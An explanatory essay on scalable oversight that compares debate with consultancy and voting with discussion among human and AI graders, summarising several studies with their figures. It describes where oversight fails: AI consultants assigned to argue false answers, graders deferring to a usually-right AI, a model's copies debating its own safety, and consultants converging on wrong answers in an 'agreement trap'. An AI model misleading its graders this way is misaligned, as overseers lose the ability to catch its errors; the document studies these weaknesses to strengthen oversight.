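A test for worldview mismatch must cover premises that the panel might lack, and its answer key must not come from a majority with the same outlook. Suppose eight judges believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno, and a ninth knows that Reno is farther west. With a correct answer key, the developer would learn that the ninth judge is worth keeping, but that judge would still lose the vote eight to one. Its knowledge would affect the score only if the developer responded to its dissent by checking a map.

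## Whether hearing both sides corrects a mistaken grader

Voting counts only verdicts, so the eight judges who were wrong about Reno never had to hear why the ninth disagreed. Debate, a protocol from AI safety research, is meant to show a single grader such reasons by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers.

### Debate and consultancy

*AI safety via debate* (2018) describes the original version as a game:

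1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each states its answer.
3. They take turns making statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. Training rewards each system for winning, so one gains only when the other loses.

In most experiments, researchers skip the training and assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one. For comparison, they use consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The judge questions this consultant for a few rounds and then decides. A judge who always accepted the consultant's answer would be right 50% of the time.

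Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer, including an ordinary user, is in effect taking part in a consultancy.

A grader who believes Los Angeles is west of Reno sees no need to check a map, and a consultant arguing for Los Angeles won't show them one. In a debate, the opponent can win by citing the longitudes, about 119.8° west for Reno and 118.2° west for Los Angeles, which show that Reno is farther west. The other debater must then dispute the numbers, which is harder than leaving them out. The case for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

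Whether that holds depends partly on the grader. If she is 80% sure of Los Angeles, the arguments must favour Reno by more than four to one before she changes her verdict, and the debater for Los Angeles can appeal to her existing mental map. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* argued that aligning advanced AI depends on unresolved questions about human rationality and bias.

Early experiments mostly avoided the problem of prior beliefs by asking about fictional stories that the judges hadn't read. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with human consultants, but found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 took over both roles. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used more persuasive AI systems and reported accuracy of 88% for debate, 78%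 for consultancy and 60% for unaided judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used AI judges on a wider range of tasks and found that debate always beat consultancy, but reliably beat unaided judging only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

### Judges who already had a view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong opinions. From 650 US survey respondents, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had used journal articles to label true or false.

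Each judge first called a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. GPT-4o then argued for one side or both over three rounds, citing a mix of reliable and unreliable sources. The judge could ask questions but couldn't read the sources, and answered again at the end. The researchers analysed 448 sessions in which GPT-4o argued one side and 448 in which it argued both.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
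|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, although Rahman and colleagues describe it as most beneficial for mainstream judges. Its lead over consultancy in final accuracy was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones, and the latter was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The lead was larger among mainstream judges mostly because consultancy made them 7.5 points less accurate and made sceptics 5 points more accurate. This difference between the groups is uncertain, because a test of whether the protocols affected them differently was not significant (p = 0.13).

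The groups also began with similar accuracy, so a judge's general outlook did little to predict their mistakes on these claims. For example, someone who believes masks work might wrongly reject the claim that homemade masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The study therefore shows that debate helped people with different outlooks, but not that it corrected mistakes caused by those outlooks.

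### A misleading adviser

The consultancy results show how judges responded when their adviser was wrong. The last two columns give the share of judges who ended with the right answer.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's answer | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 39.5% | 60.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9.3% | 27.7% |

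Most judges who held the mainstream view and started with the right answer abandoned it when the consultant argued against it. Combining the rows, mainstream judges did slightly better than sceptics when the consultant was right (86% against 82%) and much worse when it was wrong (29% against 47%). They seem to have deferred more to the consultant. People who trust official science may also be more willing to trust an AI that cites sources, but the study didn't test this.

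Compared with consultancy, debate mainly helped judges keep their right answers. Mainstream judges corrected about 43% of their wrong first answers after a debate and about 42% after a consultancy. But they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after a consultancy.

Confident mistakes were especially hard to correct. Among judges from either group who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer, hearing both sides in a debate corrected 33.3% and consultancy corrected 41.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

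Debate made judges' confidence more informative. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. It improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. A judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the judges' stated confidence after consultancy was less accurate than always reporting 50%.

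The comparison between the protocols is weakened by how judges were assigned. All 68 people took part in the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Debate's lead might therefore come partly from better or more practised judges. Selection is less of a problem for the seven-point gain, which compares judges with themselves. However, no group reconsidered its answers without hearing arguments, and reconsidering alone can correct mistakes, as it did for Emery Cooper's ratings of objections.

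### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas based on the human judges. Each prompt listed a person's age, politics, education and other traits, along with their answers to questions such as whether masks protect against COVID-19. After debates, the persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges' 70.1%.

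A developer could use such personas to predict which arguments will mislead a particular kind of grader only if the personas made the same mistakes as the people they represent. Their higher accuracy suggests that they often didn't. After debates, the AI judges' verdicts matched those of the corresponding people on 66.1% of claims with personas and 67.9% without.

If these accuracy and agreement rates cover the same claims, they can be used to estimate how many mistakes the two kinds of judge shared. Per 100 claims, people made about 30 mistakes, the persona judges made 21.5, and the two disagreed on 34. Adding the mistakes and subtracting the disagreements leaves 17.5, which counts each shared mistake twice, so they shared about nine. The persona judges therefore repeated roughly 30% of people's mistakes, while the same calculation gives 47% for GPT-4o without a persona. The personas made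 GPT-4o more accurate but also less likely to repeat the mistakes of the people it was supposed to imitate.

It is unclear why a list of someone's traits and opinions should improve accuracy. In the consultancies, the prompts with personas also gave different instructions about checking evidence. If the debate prompts did too, those instructions might explain some of the improvement.

Personas imitated the matched people better in consultancy, where they raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Assigned beliefs can also be harder to change than these debate results suggest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that AI judges given false beliefs often kept them after a debate.

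If debaters knew the grader's outlook and chose their own sides, both could also pick the side the grader favored, leaving nobody to defend the answer the grader least wanted to hear. According to *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), models tend to prefer positions that suit the judge's persona over positions that match their own prior beliefs. Assigning opposite sides, as Rahman and colleagues did, prevents this problem.

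### When the AI is usually right

A consultant that is wrong half the time is a harsh test. In practice, graders often check a system they know is usually right, which gives them a reason to defer to it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and tested whether simple forms of help made them better at catching its mistakes.

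In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 itself answered three of the four correctly. Everyone could question the chatbot freely, but half first read an argument for each of the two possible answers.

Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. Both groups would have scored higher, at 75%, by always accepting the chatbot's original answers. Reading both arguments did improve accuracy when the chatbot's original answer was wrong, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis. Only a quarter of the questions were in that category, so a 16-point improvement on them would raise overall accuracy by just four points.

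Some people found the right answer because the chatbot changed its own. The researchers read 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although GPT-3.5's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot supported the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, people found contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both. Finding contradictions would work less well with a system whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

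The second study gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, which were right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The suggested questions may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

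After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Offering a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not change this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. A participant might check three true statements in GPT-4's explanation and become more confident in its false conclusion.

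The design can't rule out another explanation, which is that the questions that misled GPT-4 may also be ones where the web pages easiest to find are misleading. People could then become more confident in the wrong answer without being biased towards it. To separate these causes, researchers could have some people research the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer. A group of ten did work without AI help and was right 73% of the time, but it was too small to settle the matter, and two of its members outscored all 106 people in the main study.

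### Why the results differ

The two studies seem to conflict, since hearing both sides beat hearing one in the first and made no significant overall difference in the second. Much of the difference could come from how often the AI was right. A grader's overall accuracy is

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong),

where p is how often the AI is right. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. With p at 0.5, that gives about 61%, well below debate's 70%. With p at 0.75, as in Recchia and colleagues' studies, the same judges would be right 72% of the time. Consultancy would overtake debate once the consultant was right about 70% of the time.

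The two protocols would still make different mistakes. The table shows what would happen if an AI answered 100 questions and got 75 right, assuming that debate is equally accurate whichever side the AI favours.

| Protocol | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 16 | 12 | 72% |
| Debate | 7 | 22 | 70% |

With debate, judges would make slightly more mistakes overall but accept fewer than half as many wrong answers. A developer training a model might prefer that, because accepting wrong answers rewards the model for giving them. But judges who knew the AI was usually right would probably defer to it more, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

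Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let the AI choose which answer to defend. A consultant was equally convincing to their AI judges whether it had chosen the right or wrong answer. With an opponent present, the judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. Recchia and colleagues' human graders also caught more of the AI's mistakes after seeing both arguments, but they didn't become noticeably worse at accepting its right answers.

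How debate compares with consultancy also depends on what kind of adviser the consultant represents. Making the consultant argue for a falsehood half the time tests how graders cope with deception, but it makes debate look better than it would against an adviser that is usually right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) does not force its consultant to argue for falsehoods. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a protocol with human judges beat consulting a modern frontier model that chose its own answer.

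Debate is also a weaker safeguard if the grader can guess which side the AI is on. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy. Suppose two copies of a model debate whether the model is safe to release. A grader who expects the model to call itself safe, and who has found it reliable on everything else, may favour the copy arguing for safety before hearing either argument. Hiding the model's own answer wouldn't remove this bias.

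### Disputes that a debate can't settle

In both studies, graders chose between two answers, and the researchers knew which was right. In practice, many outputs are only partly right, and two competing outputs may both be wrong in different ways. A grader who must choose between two flawed safety arguments could pick the better one and still approve an unsafe system. Because they knew the answers, the researchers could also count how often debate led graders to the truth. On a question nobody can yet answer, a grader's growing confidence might mean that she is getting closer to the truth or only that one debater is more persuasive.

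The disputes were also about facts. In the elder-care case, a debate could help the grader who believes the state will pay for the care home, because the opposing side could show her the bill. If she knows the cost and still puts the daughter's independence above a duty to the father, the developer might learn from the debate only which values she already holds.

A grader can learn a missing fact, such as a city's longitude, from one sentence, but may need much longer to learn the concepts behind an argument that relies on unfamiliar mathematics or an unfamiliar moral tradition. In a debate with a fixed number of short turns, a debater who must teach those concepts has fewer turns left to argue than an opponent who uses familiar ideas. Neither study tested whether graders can learn a concept this way and then use it to judge fairly.

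## Voting compared with discussion and adjudication

In adjudication, a developer with several graders asks them to explain their verdicts to each other, or to a referee, before settling on a score. This gives a dissenter the chance to persuade the others, but it takes more work than counting votes, and graders who talk may stop thinking independently.

### What a vote missed in eye scans

Doctors have faced the same choice between voting and discussion. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied retinal photographs of people with diabetes, which can damage the eye. Three retina specialists separately graded each photograph on a five-point severity scale. They then reviewed and discussed each photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

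According to the final grades, 210 of the 1,813 usable photographs showed moderate or worse disease. The specialists working alone had caught between 74% and 82% of these cases. A majority vote of their first grades would have caught 88.1% and missed the other 25.

The vote did about as well as it could have. If the specialists had missed cases independently, a majority would have caught about 87% of cases. In another 12%, only one of the three would have noticed the disease. A vote always misses these cases, but in a discussion that specialist can point out the damage to the other two.

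The comparison favours adjudication because the final grades were the standard for judging the vote. If one specialist had talked the other two into a mistake, the result would have counted as a correction. The specialists also discussed only the photographs they disagreed on, so they would not have found a case that all three had missed.

Some of the specialists' disagreements were about concepts. The official boundaries between grades turned out to be vague, and the specialists agreed on more precise ones. Some had also been using a different rule for a related condition, counting deposits up to twice as far from the centre of vision as the standard allowed. A vote would have treated their grades as different opinions about the photograph, even though the specialists were using different definitions.

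### Disagreements that discussion can resolve

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) recruited 316 online workers to find out when discussion settles a dispute. Each worker decided either whether product reviews were sarcastic or whether a sentence said that a person had lived or died in a certain place. After labelling the texts alone, they joined groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. They exchanged reasons in a text chat, then privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

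Some workers dropped out, leaving 308 groups to analyse. The type of task made no clear difference to whether a group reached agreement, but groups were less likely to agree if members thought they disagreed because the case was subjective, the definition was fuzzy or the evidence was contradictory. The researchers' model implies that if a group had a 60% chance of agreeing when no member considered the case subjective, its chance would fall to about 15% if every member did.

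Workers gave these reasons after the discussion, however, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

Groups can also agree on a wrong answer. Among the resolved cases with known answers, groups were more likely to be right if they blamed the dispute on missing context, and less likely if they thought resolving it required expertise they lacked. These estimates are imprecise but plausible, because a group can notice that one member has assumed something that isn't in the sentence, but it can't supply knowledge that none of its members has.

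The experiment also included two small comparison groups. One reconsidered its labels without any new information, and the other saw how people had disagreed but not why. Neither group clearly improved, while workers who discussed their reasons did.

Live conversation may help more than reading someone else's argument. *Cicero* (2019) reports that real-time discussion raised workers' accuracy on a similar task by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier systems with more limited exchanges.

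Discussion can give some people undue influence. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) first had three sleep technologists discuss recordings face to face. The members who were most dominant or seemed most expert sometimes swayed the others. The researchers therefore hid participants' identities in the main study, in which 36 experts adjudicated 4,543 cases. They had also noticed that changing the display settings could end a dispute without any argument.

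### People with true and false beliefs

Carro and colleagues recorded participants' beliefs, then tested voting and discussion. The 507 participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments. For example, a participant first said whether humans had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. In each condition, roughly half held the true general belief and half the false one.

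Each person then chose between two more specific statements. In the aircraft example, one was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the other was that it had funded research into such flights and given up. Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, while others took part in a consultancy. Afterward, all participants answered again. The table shows how often the answers were right.

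| Method | Who is scored | Before | After debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | Individuals | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | Individuals | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then majority vote | Groups of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then weighted vote | Groups of three | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | Individuals | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
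| Debate, then discussion with two AI judges | Individuals | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The weighted vote gave more weight to answers from more confident people. This makes some sense, because people who were more confident after a debate were more often right. Across the debate and human discussion conditions, accuracy was 61% overall and 74% among answers given with at least 75% confidence.

Among the 92 people who only read a debate, 19 switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Those who had started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% correct, so they were still wrong more often than right.

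To see whether the debate had changed people's broader beliefs, the researchers asked another 89 participants a different question on the same topic afterwards. These participants were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Talking to other people after the debate did not make participants more accurate. Of the 127 people in that condition, six switched to the right answer during the discussion and seven switched away from it. Their average confidence still rose from 66% to 71%.

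These participants had less to tell each other than those in the eye-scan and crowd-work studies, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Everyone in a room had read the same debate, none of them was an expert, and the researchers had told them not to look anything up. A retina specialist could point out something the others had overlooked, but these participants mostly had the same arguments to go over again, in conversations lasting three to ten minutes.

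### Scoring groups and scoring individuals

The 65.3% accuracy reported for weighted voting is for groups, while the 62.2% reported for discussion is for individuals, so these figures don't show that voting works better. If three people are each independently right 63% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 69% of the time. Combining the discussion participants' answers might therefore have produced a score above 65.3%, even though they learned nothing from the discussion.

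The 72 voting groups never met. Carro and colleagues formed them afterwards from people who had read the same debate, including some who later joined discussions. These 216 people improved by 13 points after the debate when scored individually and by 19.4 points when scored in groups. The people and their answers were the same, so the extra gain came from the scoring method.

Weighting votes by confidence also made less difference than it seems from the percentages. After the debate, weighted voting gave the right answer in 47 groups and ordinary majority voting in 45.

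Groups in which most members started with a false general belief were right less than half the time, even after debating and voting. They were right 41.7% of the time with majority voting and 44.4% with weighted voting, compared with 83.3% and 86.1% for groups in which most members started with a true belief.

A fairer comparison would be between votes taken in each room before and after the discussion. If the members persuaded each other of the truth, the second vote would be more accurate. If they only became more alike, it could be less accurate than the first, even if the average member had learned something.

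### Why AI panels followed the majority

Carro and colleagues also tested panels of AI judges, each instructed to hold a true or false general belief. Judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in half the panels and were outnumbered by one in the rest. Some panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed five models and gave the judges different personas. All the judges read a debate before discussing it.

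| Panel | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, required to agree | 48.96% | 44.04% |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three mixed judges, free to disagree | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven mixed judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The first row gives the accuracy of panels, and the others give the accuracy of individual judges. Only the changes in the first and last rows were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

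Forcing a consensus did the most harm to panels that started with a majority for the true belief, lowering their accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9%. Part of this may be an effect of scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to reach agreement. That happened in 4.1% of cases, which could account for up to four points of the five-point fall in overall accuracy.

The main mechanism was conformity. Being outnumbered made a judge far more likely to change its answer, whether or not it was right. When three copies were free to disagree, judges in the minority switched 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

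Conformity therefore helped some judges and hurt others. In panels of three copies that were free to disagree, the accuracy of judges with the false belief rose from 3.9% to 15.3% during the discussion, while that of judges with the true belief fell from 97.1% to 84.7%. These changes almost cancelled out because the researchers had given each belief to the same number of judges. In a real panel where most judges shared a false belief, the losses would probably outweigh the gains.

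The next table shows how often judges in the minority gave up a right answer or a wrong one.

| Panel, free to disagree | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive among copies of one model. The evidence for this is weak because the difference between right and wrong minorities was not statistically significant in their three-copy panels. They have stronger evidence that mixing judges helped, at least in panels of seven.

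The reason mixing helped is less clear. The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so either could be responsible. Some of the models were also worse at maintaining the false belief they had been told to hold, and probably knew the right answer from training. A discussion might have given them a reason to abandon their instructions, which is easier than learning a fact they had never encountered.

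The experiment also does not show that mixed panels should discuss instead of vote, because Carro and colleagues tested voting only among copies of the same model. Increasing those panels from three to seven judges brought no reliable gain, as expected when the effective number of votes is small.

Weighting votes by confidence is also riskier with AI judges than with people. Judges that had been given a false belief were more confident when they followed it than when they answered correctly. If most judges on a panel held that belief, a confidence-weighted vote could override the few that had noticed the mistake.

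### Letting the advisers settle their dispute

AI consultants can also try to settle their disagreement before a grader sees it. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI consultants identify where their arguments diverged. After reading each other's reasons, each consultant could keep its answer or adopt the other's. A weaker AI judge then read the exchange and gave its own answer.

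The experiment used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two consultants had started with the right answer. Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy after this process, 49.2% after an ordinary debate, and 57.0% after reading separate arguments from the two consultants, with no exchange between them.

In a comparison using one pair of consultants, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments, while weaker ones find it easier to check a conclusion the consultants have already reached.

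But the judges may have done little checking. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judges then accepted the shared answer more than 99% of the time. When both consultants settled on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an "agreement trap", the judge almost never rejected it. A developer who knew which consultant was usually better could have scored 64.6% by always taking that consultant's original answer.

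This approach moves the problem from the grader to the consultants. It could help a grader who holds a false belief if the consultants know better and report honestly. If they share the belief, the grader will see two capable systems agree and have even less reason to question the belief.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

These studies suggest that developers should choose a remedy according to why the graders disagree, or why they might all be wrong.

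| Cause of the error or disagreement | Remedy | When the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | Vote or average | Most graders make the same mistake |
| A missed fact or a misreading | Discuss the reasons | Nobody has the fact, or the person who has it gives in |
| Different values | Record the split | The difference depends on a hidden factual mistake |
| A gap that all the graders share | Check outside the group | Nobody thinks to ask for a check |

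Researchers have already built parts of such a system. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) distinguishes uncertainty caused by ambiguity from uncertainty caused by disagreement, and sends cases to discussion when disagreement is the main problem. Participants then write a guideline for similar cases, so one discussion can resolve more than one case. This would have suited the retina specialists, who needed to agree on definitions as well as on individual photographs.

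Medicine also has an example of recording disagreement between scorers. *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* (2023) describes a system that gives the probability of each sleep stage as well as a single label. The researchers compared those probabilities with the verdicts of six to twelve human scorers. A developer could record a dispute about values in the same way, along with the reasons on each side.

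The reasons given in a discussion can be useful to people who weren't part of it. *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity* reports an experiment in which ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading specialists' deliberations. From a label alone, they would have learned what the specialists concluded but not what to look for.

### One disputed answer from start to finish

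The following procedure is inferred from this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The most similar tested procedure comes from the sarcasm study, where people labelled texts alone, discussed them and then privately revised their labels.

Suppose five graders score the chatbot's advice that the daughter should take her father in. Each grader first writes down a score out of 10 and a reason. They then read one another's unsigned reasons, discuss them, and privately revise their scores. All the numbers are invented.

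| Grader | First score | Reason for the score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Children owe their parents care | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | Agrees, but finds the answer wordy | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | Thinks it tells the daughter to quit her job | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | Thinks the state would pay for a care home | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | Puts the daughter's independence first | 4 |

If a score of 5 or more counts as acceptable, a vote on the first scores would reject the answer by three to two. During the discussion, grader 1 shows grader 3 that the answer only suggests working shorter hours, and grader 2 shows grader 4 the rules on who pays for care. Graders 3 and 4 raise their scores because they have learned something about the answer or the world, and the answer now passes by four to one.

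Grader 5 accepts all the facts and still gives it a 4. The developer shouldn't press her to agree, and shouldn't replace the five scores with their average of 6.6. It would be more informative to record that the four graders who accept the duty to parents averaged 7.25, while Grader 5, who puts independence first, gave a 4. The differences among the four are small enough to treat as noise.

Suppose the answer also says that a nurse can visit the father twice a day, and all five graders believe it, but the local service offers only two visits a week. Neither a vote nor a discussion would reveal the error, so the developer needs someone who knows the service to check the claim. The correction should lower every grader's accuracy score for the answer, even if the grader likes its conclusion.

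The order of the steps matters because scores given before the discussion show how much the graders disagreed before they could influence one another. Written reasons make it less likely that knowledge held by only one grader will be lost, and hiding names reduces deference to the most senior person. Letting graders revise their scores privately puts less pressure on a dissenter than a public vote does, although the AI panels show that graders may conform even when nobody requires them to.

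A referee still has to decide which reasons are factual mistakes and which express values, and the referee's own outlook can affect that decision. A referee who considers filial duty old-fashioned might treat grader 1's reason as an error. The graders' explanations can also mislead, so the developer should check that supplying the missing fact changes the score, as it did for grader 4.

Using the full procedure on every output would cost too much. Krause and colleagues adjudicated only about 0.22% of the images they used to develop an eye-disease model. They used those images to tune the model rather than to train it directly. Its performance improved substantially, although they made other improvements at the same time. An AI developer could likewise reserve adjudication for disputed answers and for the examples used to check a reward model. It should also have outsiders check a random sample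 of unanimous verdicts, to catch shared mistakes like the one about the nurse.

To test the procedure, researchers could randomly assign graders to vote, reconsider alone or exchange reasons about the same answers. Some answers should contain mistakes that only one grader can notice, and others should contain mistakes that none of them can. The researchers would need to score each method for both individuals and groups. Among the experts who judged AI safety proposals, discussion raised agreement only for judgments they held with strong confidence, so the test should also measure whether graders become more accurate or only more certain.
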